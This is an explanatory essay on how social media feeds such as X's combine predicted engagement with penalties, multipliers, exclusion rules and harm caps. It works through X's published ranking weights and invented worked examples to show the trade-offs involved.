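# Ranking feeds for engagement and the public interest: penalties, constraints and fiduciary duties

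## What does a feed rank by, and what would count as the public interest?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, and puts them in order. Social media and video feeds are the most familiar kind. Some of them originally listed posts newest first, and switched to a personalized order once people followed more accounts than they could keep up with. Instagram switched in 2016. Its users had been missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023). Facebook, LinkedIn, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) now also personalize the order of their main feeds.

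Whoever sets a feed's order decides, in effect, what a person with twenty minutes to spare will read. The order also affects people other than the reader, such as the person a post is about or the neighbours of someone who believes a false post.

### From opening the app to seeing a post

X is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and in August 2026 it added the filters and the ranking weights. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that the public code is the code in use. Still, the published code is the most detailed account outsiders have of how a feed handles a single request.

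When someone opens the feed, the system looks up which accounts they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidate posts. According to X's description of the code (2026), some are recent posts from followed accounts, and others come from accounts the person doesn't follow, selected by a model trained to match posts with people. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts with authors or keywords the person has blocked or muted.

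For each post left, a neural network estimates how likely this particular person is to take each of a long list of actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering, but also choosing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The unwelcome actions carry negative weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100, and that a feed is ranking two posts for one viewer. The first is a friend's holiday photo, which the viewer has a 20% chance of liking, a 1% chance of replying to and a 0.01% chance of reporting, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.29. The second is a clip of an amateur football referee making a bad mistake, with a mocking caption that names the school where the referee teaches.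 The corresponding chances are 10%, 5% and 0.1%, so it scores 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.50. The clip ranks first, although the viewer is half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it.

Engineers train models on past behaviour to predict the probabilities accurately. The weights, as *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) points out, express how much the company values each action, and accuracy cannot settle that. The weights also change over time. X has changed some of its own several times since August, according to the releases compared in Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

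The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, so that one account cannot fill the screen, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of theirs. The system picks the top 50 posts, runs a separate check for spam, gore and other content that X's rules restrict, and shows 35. It adds advertisements last, and X may reorder ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears beside content the advertiser would dislike.

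Facebook's feed goes through much the same steps. Meta, its owner, describes more than 100 prediction models, including some that estimate whether a person would call a post "worth your time" in a survey and whether a post is "problematic" and should reach fewer people. Some newer systems combine the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and *OneMall* (2026) describes an end-to-end design for shopping on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The Yandex model still ends by adding up several predictions with fixed weights, so its designers still have to choose which predictions to include and how much weight to give each.

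### Why predicted engagement?

Engagement means what a user observably does with a particular post, such as watching, liking, sharing, clicking or replying. Retention means whether the user comes back to the service, and companies usually measure it by counting daily or monthly active users.

Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, chiefly because people use the service more when their feeds are ranked this way. When Facebook tested a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent fell by 3% within ten days. In a larger test in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These results are collected in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop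 with staff from seven platforms. Several of those platforms had also found lasting drops in retention. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, puts the gain in daily users from ranking at between 1% and 9%.

These experiments compare a chronological feed with the company's usual ranking, which includes quality scores and hundreds of other terms besides predicted engagement. They are good evidence that a ranked feed holds people's attention better than a chronological one, but much weaker evidence that the engagement terms account for the whole difference or that the current weights are the best ones, even for the company. They also measured effects only on readers, not on the people who post or on readers' friends.

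Clicks and replies are also convenient to rank by, because they arrive immediately and in enormous numbers, and a user's past habits predict them well. Nobody can observe how much one post adds to the chance that a user will still be using the platform next year, so analysts have to infer it from long experiments. Survey answers are scarce compared with clicks and replies, and one platform at the workshop reported that its model's predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the answers users gave.

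### What a ranking can serve

A feed can rank posts by what a user does now, by what the user would endorse on reflection, or by the effects on other people. The clip of the referee does very well by the first standard, because a football fan stops scrolling, watches it twice and writes a joke underneath. Asked the next day, the fan might call it a waste of time, or might sincerely say it was the funniest thing in the feed. Meanwhile, strangers send abuse to the school, pupils pass the clip around, and the league loses a referee. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on someone outside the transaction and is missing from the company's accounts. If the referee has no account on the app, the system also has no behaviour of theirs to predict.

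People sometimes engage with posts they would not choose on reflection. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they later say they dislike it. In a 2022 experiment on Twitter, people shown posts from their own ranked timelines were less keen to see more of the political ones. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* that X's feed prioritised engagement. 404 Media reported the finding in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Surveys are the usual way of trying to close the gap between what people engage with and what they want.

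Closing it would not necessarily help the referee. Cunningham notes that platforms have often been disappointed to learn how favourably users view content that the company considers offensive or harmful. Facebook did try asking about effects beyond the viewer, with the question "Is this kind of post good for the world?", but viewers were still answering it. The wording matters a great deal, and former employees have said the company settled on this question because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Letting users adjust their own feeds has the same limit. Arcamona and colleagues concede that such controls treat ranking as an individual matter and may not address its effects on society.

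"Public interest" here means the interests of people other than the viewer and the company, and "public-interest weighting" means any penalty, bonus or limit in a ranking that is meant to serve them. These people include the creators whose work a recommender promotes or ranks low and the people whom a post discusses, both of whom *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) lists as having a stake in the system. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* focuses more on democratic societies and the spread of extremist movements and conspiracy theories. These interests can conflict. A clip that shames a referee and a clip that exposes a bribe-taking official may draw the same angry replies, and a rule that ranks both low would protect the referee but make it harder for the public to learn about the bribery.

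Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a public good, and at present the company's own designers usually do. Ekstrand and colleagues object to this and want users, creators and others affected to share in designing and evaluating the system. Their proposal would change who chooses the goals, but the choice would be just as open to dispute.

People close to the industry dispute the premise that companies care only about engagement. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) gives the common view, that platforms usually tune these systems for engagement, retention or revenue and not necessarily for accuracy or well-being. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, answer that the aim is "user value", and that Instagram refuses to recommend some sensational or misleading posts however much engagement they attract. That is a fair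 correction, since no big feed runs on engagement alone. But "user value" counts only benefits to users, and the argument that a company must look after its platform's health in order to last appeals to the company's interest, so it covers the referee only where that interest does.

### Who flags a post

A ranking system needs some sign of harm to others before it can act on it. One such sign is a flag, which marks content as harmful, false or illegal. Flags come from several sources, both people and programs.

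- Users report posts, hide them or choose "not interested", and some do so strategically, to push down an opponent.
- Professional fact-checkers rate particular claims, and Meta lists a rating of false or partially false from one of its independent partners among the signals its feed uses.
- Crowd reviewers are volunteers who add context to misleading posts, as in X's Community Notes, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful.
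- Authorities such as courts, regulators and legislatures can require a platform to restrict content, and X's August code contained a filter written for Brazil's electoral law that keeps certain posts out of recommendations.
- Automated classifiers estimate the probability that a post contains nudity, violence, spam or some other category, and they can score every post, including those no human has looked at.

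A company can remove a flagged post, or leave it up and subtract an amount from its ranking score. The subtraction is called a penalty, and showing the post lower down or to fewer people as a result is called demotion. Thorburn and colleagues found penalty terms, often called "integrity signals", in all the major feeds about which public information exists.

### Three numbers that need not agree

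People often say that a platform "maximises engagement", which could refer to the formula that orders posts, the target a team has to meet or the figure the company shows investors. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. The ranking function uses predictions, such as the chance of a click. To decide whether to launch a change, a team runs an A/B test, which gives the change to a random group of users for a week or two and compares them with everyone else. The team's target usually covers six to twelve months, and managers check it by comparison with users who never received the team's changes. The company's headline goals, such as revenue or daily users, are the highest level.

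Ordinary cases show the gap between levels. The Yandex team ranked music by a weighted sum of predictions and reported a 1.41% rise in active users as its result. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and gave weight to watch time. Clicks dropped at first, so the change would have looked like a failure if judged by clicks alone, but retention later rose.

Investors generally see even less of the ranking. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that most publicly traded platforms publish one non-financial number each quarter, the count of active users, and that he knew of none that published total engagement. Teams at these companies still often have short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure, though their leaders would generally trade a good deal of it for retention. If a team takes points off clips like the referee's, the ranking score makes some allowance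 for the referee, the two-week test may show a loss of comments, and the quarterly user count may not change.

The investors' figure also matters legally, because a company's directors owe a fiduciary duty to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the referee. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf.

### When would better engineering be enough?

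Some conflicts between a feed and the public are technical, meaning that better prediction, measurement or design would remove them while everyone's interests stayed the same. For example, users click on a headline that promises a revelation and delivers nothing, feel cheated and, over some months, open the app less. The company loses too, but doesn't notice because it has been counting clicks. Once it can see the damage to retention, it has its own reason to demote the headline. Cunningham reports that low-quality content typically hurts retention, and that platforms add quality scores to their rankings partly for this reason.

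A conflict is structural if it would remain even with perfect predictions and measurements. Suppose a system knew exactly how many fans would come back tomorrow because of the referee's clip, and exactly what the referee would go through. If the fans enjoyed the clip and the company gained from their return, the company would still benefit from showing a clip that harms the referee. Cunningham thinks such cases are common because abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics often draw engagement, and demoting them often reduces retention. There is little public evidence for this, and he found the one outside experiment he cites odd.

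The test must hold interests fixed. If advertisers avoided the clip, or a court made the company compensate the referee, the company might no longer gain by showing it, and the conflict could end without any improvement in the software. Many real disputes mix the two kinds. A company may overlook the referee's trouble and also profit from the clip. A better classifier would fix the oversight, but the company would still profit from the clip.

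## How is a penalty for flagged content combined with predicted engagement?

The simplest way is to subtract an amount for harm from the weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ) − λ × H

H is the predicted harm, such as the probability that a post breaks a rule or that a fact-checker would rate it false. λ (lambda) is a number the company chooses to set the exchange rate between harm and engagement. If a reply has a weight of 5 and λ is 10, the company will give up two expected replies to avoid one unit of predicted harm. If λ is 0, a flag doesn't affect the order. At any moderate λ, a harmful post with enough predicted engagement can still rank first despite the penalty.

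The company has to choose the size of λ and what H measures. The choice of H can matter more, although the size of λ gets most of the attention, as the arguments over X's code showed. In the sum that X published, the harm terms cover only things the viewer might do.

### The weights X published

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The fullest list is in Antipov (2026), a Russian news article titled *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Social Media Today gives the same figures, rounded, from Truman Dickerson of Business Insider.

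| What the viewer may do | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The sum also includes dozens of smaller terms, such as 0.4 for opening the post, 0.2 for following an external link, and 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing.

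The negative weights in the table are so large because the actions are rare. People hardly ever report anything, so a report needs a large weight to affect the order. Since the weights have to allow for how often people take each action, they don't directly show how bad X thinks each one is. A mute has nearly twice the weight of a block, but that doesn't necessarily mean X considers it worse.

In May, X wrote that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system. This refers to the neural network's inputs, which now come from users' past behaviour, but people at X still choose each number in the table.

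### A calm post against a provocative one

Suppose a town has changed its recycling collection, and a feed is ranking two posts about it for one resident. In the calm post, a neighbour explains which bin goes out on which day. In the provocative post, someone falsely claims that the council tips all the recycling into landfill anyway, and asks what kind of idiot still sorts it. The example uses invented probabilities and X's weights from August, and omits the other terms.

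| Action (weight) | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply (5) | 1% → 0.050 | 6% → 0.300 |
| Repost (1) | 2% → 0.020 | 2% → 0.020 |
| Report (−234) | 0.01% → −0.023 | 0.05% → −0.117 |
| Score | 0.097 | 0.223 |

The provocative post ranks first by a wide margin. It earns 0.34 points before the penalty, 0.30 of them from replies, and the penalty for a possible report removes about a third of the total.

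The calm post ranks first only if 0.34 − 234p < 0.097, where p is the chance that the provocative post is reported. So p must exceed about 0.10%, which is roughly one report for every 960 times the feed shows the post to people like this resident, or twice the rate assumed in the table. Below that rate, the penalty lowers the provocative post's score, but the post still ranks first.

The reply term counts an angry reply the same as a grateful one. In a post quoted by 404 Media, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, content made to provoke anger. X's remedy was to give predicted replies more weight when the post comes from a friend, which Bier described as a "15x boost". *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a smaller boost in the code. For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply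 weight of 5, making it four times as large.

In the example, if the neighbour who posts the bin schedule is a friend, the calm post's reply term rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Its score becomes 0.247, and it ranks above a stranger's rumour. But if a friend posts the rumour, the rumour's score rises to 1.12. The boost favours friends over strangers, and among friends it favours those whose posts are most likely to get a reply.

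### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. When someone reports the recycling rumour, the system therefore doesn't deduct 234 points from it in anyone's feed. Soon after the release, people were wrongly repeating that a single report wipes out 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. X's engineers added an explanation to the code on 14 August.

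In X's explanation, Antipov writes that a viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. The weight on reports is 468 times the weight on likes in size, so the report term on average subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

One *expected* report weighs as much as 468 expected likes, or about 47 expected replies. If the predicted probability of a report rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the post's score falls as much as it would if the predicted probability of a like fell by about 47 points. These ratios show how X weighs predicted reports against predicted likes and replies, not how many actual likes or replies offset an actual report.

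An actual report affects the ranking indirectly, because the model learns from it. According to Antipov's description of X's comments, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave in similar ways. Social Media Today says the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned, which is true of a single calculation but too narrow for the system as a whole.

X also counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed. This guards against a familiar abuse, in which a group shares a link in a chat and everyone reports the post at once. But it also excludes reports from some of the people with the best reasons to complain. If the teachers at the referee's school open the mocking clip from a colleague's link and all report it, their reports probably won't count toward its ranking. The reports may still matter elsewhere, since they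 can feed moderation and safety systems outside the formula, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out.

### How the weights have moved

Multiplying every weight by the same number would not change the order of posts. Only the ratios between weights matter, so it is easy to misread a change in the weights.

The weights Twitter published in April 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback such as "not interested" and −369 for a report, according to a guide by the software vendor PostEverywhere (2026). A reply that the post's author engaged with counted 75. The report weight has since shrunk by more than a third, but the reply weight has shrunk by a larger proportion, to 5, so a report now counts for more relative to a reply. Under the 2023 weights, the recycling rumour would have kept its lead until the chance of a report passed 0.18%, compared with 0.10% under the August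 2026 weights. The 2023 figure uses only the ordinary reply weight, and the post could have scored much higher if its author had engaged with the replies. The comparison is also rough because the older system used a different model, whose probabilities may not have been on the same scale.

The weight on "not interested" has instead become more negative since August, moving in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December, according to Mick's AI-assisted reading of each release. Over the same period, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty has therefore weakened relative to a like, because one "not interested" cancelled out 86 likes in August and cancels out 79 now. The weight on a report stayed at −234, so the number of likes it cancels out fell from 468 to about 330. These changes make almost no difference in the recycling example, because the rumour's score comes mainly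 from replies.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that the heavy weight the 2023 formula gave to negative feedback is good, because users can improve their own feeds by spending a little time marking unwanted posts.

### Viewers who would never report it

The negative terms are based on predictions of what *this viewer* will do, and people seldom report a post they agree with. Another resident, who has long suspected the council of lying, has a 20% chance of liking the recycling rumour, a 6% chance of replying, a 5% chance of reposting it and a 0.001% chance of reporting it. The rumour scores 0.448 for this resident, after the report term takes off about 0.002. A resident who works at the sorting plant has a 1% chance of liking the rumour, a 6% chance of replying, a 0.5% chance of reposting it and a 0.2% chance of reporting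 it, which gives a score of −0.158.

The feed thus hides the rumour from the person who knows it is false and could have corrected it, and shows it to the person who will believe it and pass it on. This may happen even when both predictions are accurate. Raising the weight on reports would not help much, because even at ten times its present size, the term would take only 0.023 points off the rumour's score for the suspicious resident. It would mostly hide the rumour further from people who already dislike it.

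A penalty that is the same for every viewer avoids this. Suppose a classifier or a fact-checker puts the probability that the claim is false at 0.9, and λ is 0.4. The system then subtracts 0.36 from the rumour's score for every viewer. The suspicious resident's score for the rumour drops from 0.448 to 0.088, just under the 0.097 of the bin schedule (assuming that post scores the same for this resident). Meta's feed already uses fact-checkers' ratings and predictions that a post is "problematic", so it has the inputs for a penalty of this sort.

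The penalty relies on fact-checkers, crowd reviewers or ordinary users to judge the post correctly, and a wrong judgment lowers it in everyone's feed. A uniform penalty also demotes a rumour as much for a journalist investigating it as for someone likely to believe it.

If H measured harm to other people, it would vary between viewers in nearly the opposite way to the probability of a report. Showing the rumour to the plant worker does little damage, but if the suspicious resident sees it, their household may stop sorting its rubbish and a dozen friends may hear why. The penalty should therefore be largest for the viewer least likely to report the rumour. A company could try to predict this harm, but it would have to estimate how gullible each user is and treat them accordingly, which many users would resent if they found out, so a uniform penalty is a reasonable compromise.

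Viewer-specific penalties suit harms to the viewer. A surgeon may want to see footage of an operation that would upset someone else, and there is no reason to show both people the same amount of it. But it is a mistake to expect the same penalty term to protect anyone other than the viewer, such as the council or the referee.

X has been building something closer to a uniform penalty. Since 19 November its code has included labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies do not count when the system ranks a labelled post. The label is the same for every viewer. If the recycling rumour received the reply label, its score for the resident in the table would fall from 0.223 to −0.077. For the suspicious resident, it would fall only to 0.148, still ahead of the bin schedule, because that resident also likes and reposts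 the rumour. The label targets how a post seeks attention, not whether it is true. Mick found that X now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates in each feed, but could not confirm that the final switch is on because X hasn't published it.

### Demotion by multiplication

A system can also shrink the whole score instead of subtracting from it:

final score = m × score, with m between 0 and 1

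X already multiplies post scores by penalties for purposes unrelated to harm. The multiplier for repeated posts by one author is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of that author's posts already placed higher. A third post therefore keeps 44% of its score, a fourth keeps 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. X also applies a 0.75 multiplier to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows.

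Subtraction takes the same amount whatever the post's engagement score, while a multiplier takes more from higher scores. For example, the rumour's score of 0.223 falls to −0.137 if 0.36 is subtracted and to 0.067 if it is multiplied by 0.3. Either is enough to put it below the bin schedule. When a friend posts the rumour, its score of 1.12 falls to 0.76 by subtraction and to 0.34 by multiplication. The multiplier takes more from any post that scores above about 0.51, so it penalises the posts with the highest predicted engagement more heavily. If the company later doubles all its engagement weights, the multiplier still removes the same share of each score, but a fixed subtraction removes only half the share it did before.

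Multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it, because the result is closer to zero. For example, a stranger's post at −0.158 would rise to −0.119. X's system avoids this by moving all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero immediately after the sum. Those posts keep their original order and rank below every other post.

The best-known proposal for using multipliers against harmful content is in Zuckerberg's 2018 note on the rise in engagement near the limit of the rules. He called posts close to that limit "borderline content" and proposed to cut their distribution more the closer they came to it. In the formula, m would start at 1 for harmless posts and fall as predicted severity rose. It has to fall faster than engagement grows. If posts just inside the limit attract three times the engagement of harmless ones, a multiplier of 0.5 still gives them a higher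 score, and only a multiplier below a third makes them less rewarding to write than harmless posts.

Zuckerberg was mainly concerned with that incentive. He argued that tightening the rules and removing more content would not eliminate it, because the same rise in engagement appears wherever a company draws the line, so authors would move toward the new one. This is a good argument for a graded penalty over a yes-or-no rule. A graded penalty requires a classifier that can estimate *how close* a post is to breaking a rule, which is harder than deciding whether it does. The multiplier must also be steep enough to outweigh the engagement it is meant to offset. If the curve is too shallow, borderline content will still outrank other posts, even though the company can truthfully say that it demotes such content.

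X's code contains a cruder version, which Mick found switched off. A stranger's post would lose 70% of its score if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often. X's name for what this detects is "negativity", but both of the recycling posts would exceed the repost limit, including the bin schedule, because people repost useful things as well as infuriating ones.

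### Exclusion and removal

A post can still be recommended after a penalty or multiplier is applied to its score if its predicted engagement is high enough. A platform can instead exclude the post from recommendations regardless of predicted engagement. Followers may still see it, but the feed won't show it to anyone else. Such limits, which also include caps on a flagged post's views, have their own problems.

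X makes this decision in a visibility system separate from the ranking. For each post and viewer, the system shows the post, puts it behind a warning the viewer can tap through, or drops it. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow go through 26 extra checks. Some of these use high-recall classifiers, which are tuned to catch nearly all spam but also catch some innocent posts. X evidently accepts those errors to avoid recommending a stranger's spam, but not when they would hide a post from someone who chose to follow its author.

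The labels behind these checks cover spam, malicious links, sexual content, graphic violence, abuse, hateful and violent speech, impersonation and election interference, among others. By Mick's reading, a post labelled as insulting someone never reaches non-followers in the "For You" feed. Antipov notes that exclusion explains why authors commonly find that new viewers suddenly stop arriving, even though the post is still visible on their own profile and regular readers react as usual. Users tend to call this shadowbanning.

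How much exclusion helps the referee depends largely on who posted the clip. It would leave a clip from an account with forty followers almost unseen, but an account with two million could still show it to all of them, and they could copy the link. One of X's election-related labels can go further and confine a post to its author's own page. Only removal takes a post away from everyone, including those who already have the link, but it is also the most harmful mistake if the clip turns out to show an official taking a bribe.

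X's remaining steps after the sum serve other purposes. One lifts a single recent post from a small account to around the 15th or 16th position to give it a chance to be noticed. In August the author needed fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views. Mick now puts the follower limit at 50,000 and says the post is shown only to people who read its language. Another step reorders roughly the top 150 posts so that similar ones don't all appear together, even if some posts then rank above others with higher scores.

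### What X still withholds

In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X says it wants people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach and whether the system is fair. The August release does much to make that possible. An earlier release in 2026 left out the weights, although Twitter had published them in 2023, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported complaints about the omission.

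X has published the weights again, but outsiders cannot reproduce the probabilities that the weights are applied to. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, lists the trained parameters of X's live ranking model and the way it assembles each user's history among the things X withheld. Outsiders have the model's design, the code for training it and some synthetic data to try it on. They can work out what a 0.05% chance of a report would do to a post, but not whether X's model would give a particular post 0.05% or 0.005%. In the recycling example, that difference determines the size of the penalty. Publishing the weights also does not answer an objection from John Thickstun, a researcher Engadget interviewed, that more and more of the decision takes place inside neural networks that even the company's own engineers do not fully understand.

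X also withheld the instructions it gives to Grox, the service that labels posts, and replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. These cutoffs set how high a classifier's confidence must be before X excludes a post from recommendations. The published code would look the same whether a platform excluded posts at a 50% estimated chance of abuse or only at 95%, although the two policies would affect users very differently. Some other settings depend on which experiment a user is in.

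One reason to keep some of these details private is that people can use them to game a ranking, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023. X's code now refers to a check for "copy link bait", posts that ask readers to copy the link, which is the action with the highest weight in the table.

Authors can learn a little about their own posts from Under the Hood, a tool X is testing with a random group of accounts at least a year old. According to the TechCrunch article quoted by Slashdot, the tool provides a file of the labels X has applied to an account or its posts over the past calendar month. The file gives totals, so an author can tell that X limited something.

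## What changes when the public interest is a limit instead of a penalty?

A company that subtracts a penalty for harm when ranking a feed chooses the size of the penalty, which then determines how much harm results. It could instead set a limit on harm and work out the penalty needed to meet it. The feed would still maximise predicted engagement, but only among rankings that keep average exposure to flagged content at or below the limit.

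Engineers have long studied such limits for commercial purposes. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) describes a feed that maximizes clicks while keeping revenue above a set level, and *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) caps the number of advertisements. The nearest public-interest equivalent is a company-wide goal for prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Cunningham and colleagues list it alongside revenue and daily users. Managers check such a goal afterwards, whereas a constraint applies during ranking.

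### Five posts for three places

Suppose a feed has room for three of five posts, each with predicted engagement e and predicted harm h.

| Post | e | h | e − 5h | 2e − 5h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| B | 9 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| C | 8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Without a limit, the feed shows A, B and C, for a total engagement of 27 and a total harm of 1.2. If the company caps total harm at 0.7, or about 0.23 per post, the best feed is A, B and D, with an engagement of 25 and a harm of exactly 0.7. A fixed penalty of 5 per unit of harm leads to the same feed.

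If every engagement value doubles, C returns to the feed under the fixed penalty, as the last column shows, and harm rises back to 1.2. The cap still produces A, B and D, but a penalty would now have to exceed 8 to produce the same feed.

Whether the cap responds better depends on why the numbers doubled. If the company retrained its model and the new one gives higher probabilities for every post, nothing has changed for users, and C has returned only because of the retraining. If people really are twice as engaged, someone who thinks harm can be traded against engagement at a fixed rate should accept C. A multiplier on the whole score would also keep C out after a uniform doubling, but not after a news event that makes only the harmful posts more engaging. If only A and C double, the penalty has to exceed 20 to keep C out.

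### Where the multiplier comes from

Let xᵢ be 1 if the feed shows post i and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the cap. The problem is to choose three posts so as to

maximise Σ eᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ c

The usual method moves the limit into the objective, with a multiplier μ (mu) that charges for every unit of harm above the cap and gives credit for every unit below it:

Σ eᵢxᵢ − μ(Σ hᵢxᵢ − c) = Σ (eᵢ − μhᵢ)xᵢ + μc

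The last term is the same for every feed, so for a given μ the best feed is the three posts with the highest e − μh. The system then finds the smallest μ that brings harm down to the cap. This is the same formula as a penalty, with μ in place of λ, but the company no longer chooses μ directly.

To check that this gives the right answer, suppose sorting by e − μh produces a feed with total engagement e\* and harm exactly c. Any other feed, with totals e′ and h′, must satisfy e′ − μh′ ≤ e\* − μc, which rearranges to e′ ≤ e\* − μ(c − h′). If the other feed also respects the cap, c − h′ is at least zero, so its engagement cannot be higher than e\*.

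The multiplier μ, which economists call a shadow price, measures the engagement given up per unit of harmful exposure avoided. Swapping C for D loses 2 units of engagement and avoids 0.5 units of exposure, a rate of 4. The next swap, A for E, loses 5 and avoids 0.6, a rate of about 8.3. Any μ between 4 and 8.3 therefore gives A, B and D, which is why a penalty of 5 worked. With thousands of posts, the steps are much smaller, so the range narrows to nearly a single number.

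At exactly μ = 4, C and D both score 6, and a system that breaks the tie the wrong way exceeds the cap. Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022), in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, give an example with the same problem and suggest making the multiplier slightly larger than the calculation requires. Because a live feed has only about 50 milliseconds to produce a ranking, too little to solve a large optimisation problem, they solve it beforehand for a sample of users and train a model to predict the multiplier for other users. The live system then only has to adjust the scores and sort, provided that moving a post down the screen reduces its engagement and harm by the same proportion.

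Another approach corrects the multiplier as the system runs. *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023) divides exposure among channels of content and updates the multiplier after every request, based on how much of each channel's allowance remains. In the five-post example, suppose μ rises by four times any excess over the cap. After engagement doubles, the first feed shows A, B and C and exceeds the cap by 0.5, so μ goes from 5 to 7. The second feed shows the same posts, which raises μ to 9, and the third drops C. Because the first two users have already seen C, later feeds must stay below the cap for a while for the average to meet it.

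### The Pareto front

Five posts can be combined into ten feeds of three, but only four of these are worth considering. For each of the other six, another feed does better on engagement or harm and no worse on the other. The feed with A, C and D, for instance, has an engagement of 24 and a harm of 1.1, and the feed with A, B and D is better on both.

| Feed | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| B, D, E | 20 | 0.1 |
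| B, C, D | 23 | 0.6 |
| A, B, D | 25 | 0.7 |
| A, B, C | 27 | 1.2 |

This set of best trade-offs is called the Pareto front. An algorithm can find it and discard everything else, but it cannot determine which of the four feeds is right. Moving from the last row to the one above reduces engagement by 2 units, a loss to the viewers and the company, and reduces harm to other people by 0.5 units. The data establish that rate, but whether to accept it depends on how much the viewers' enjoyment and the company's gain should count against the harm to others. A programmer could write an answer into the code, but the algorithm would then be applying the programmer's judgment.

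No value of μ makes the system show B, C and D. Once μ passes 8.3, E replaces A and harm falls directly from 0.7 to 0.1. This matters less if the cap applies to average harm. To meet an average cap of 0.6, the system can show A, B and D five times out of six and B, D and E the sixth time. Average engagement is then about 24.2, compared with 23 from showing B, C and D every time.

Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, drew fronts like this for posts on X. They scored each post's credibility by combining Community Notes with a language model's judgment, and measured its engagement value as the logarithm of its likes. They then sorted the posts by a weighted sum of the two and varied the weight over a wide range, which traced a curve from the most-liked order to the most credible one. They also tested a method that uses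 only the order in which posts arrive, without the scores behind it, and it came within 7% of the front. A browser extension could therefore do much of this without the platform's help. Every post in the test already had a Community Note, so an ordinary feed might have a different front. The paper does not recommend a weight.

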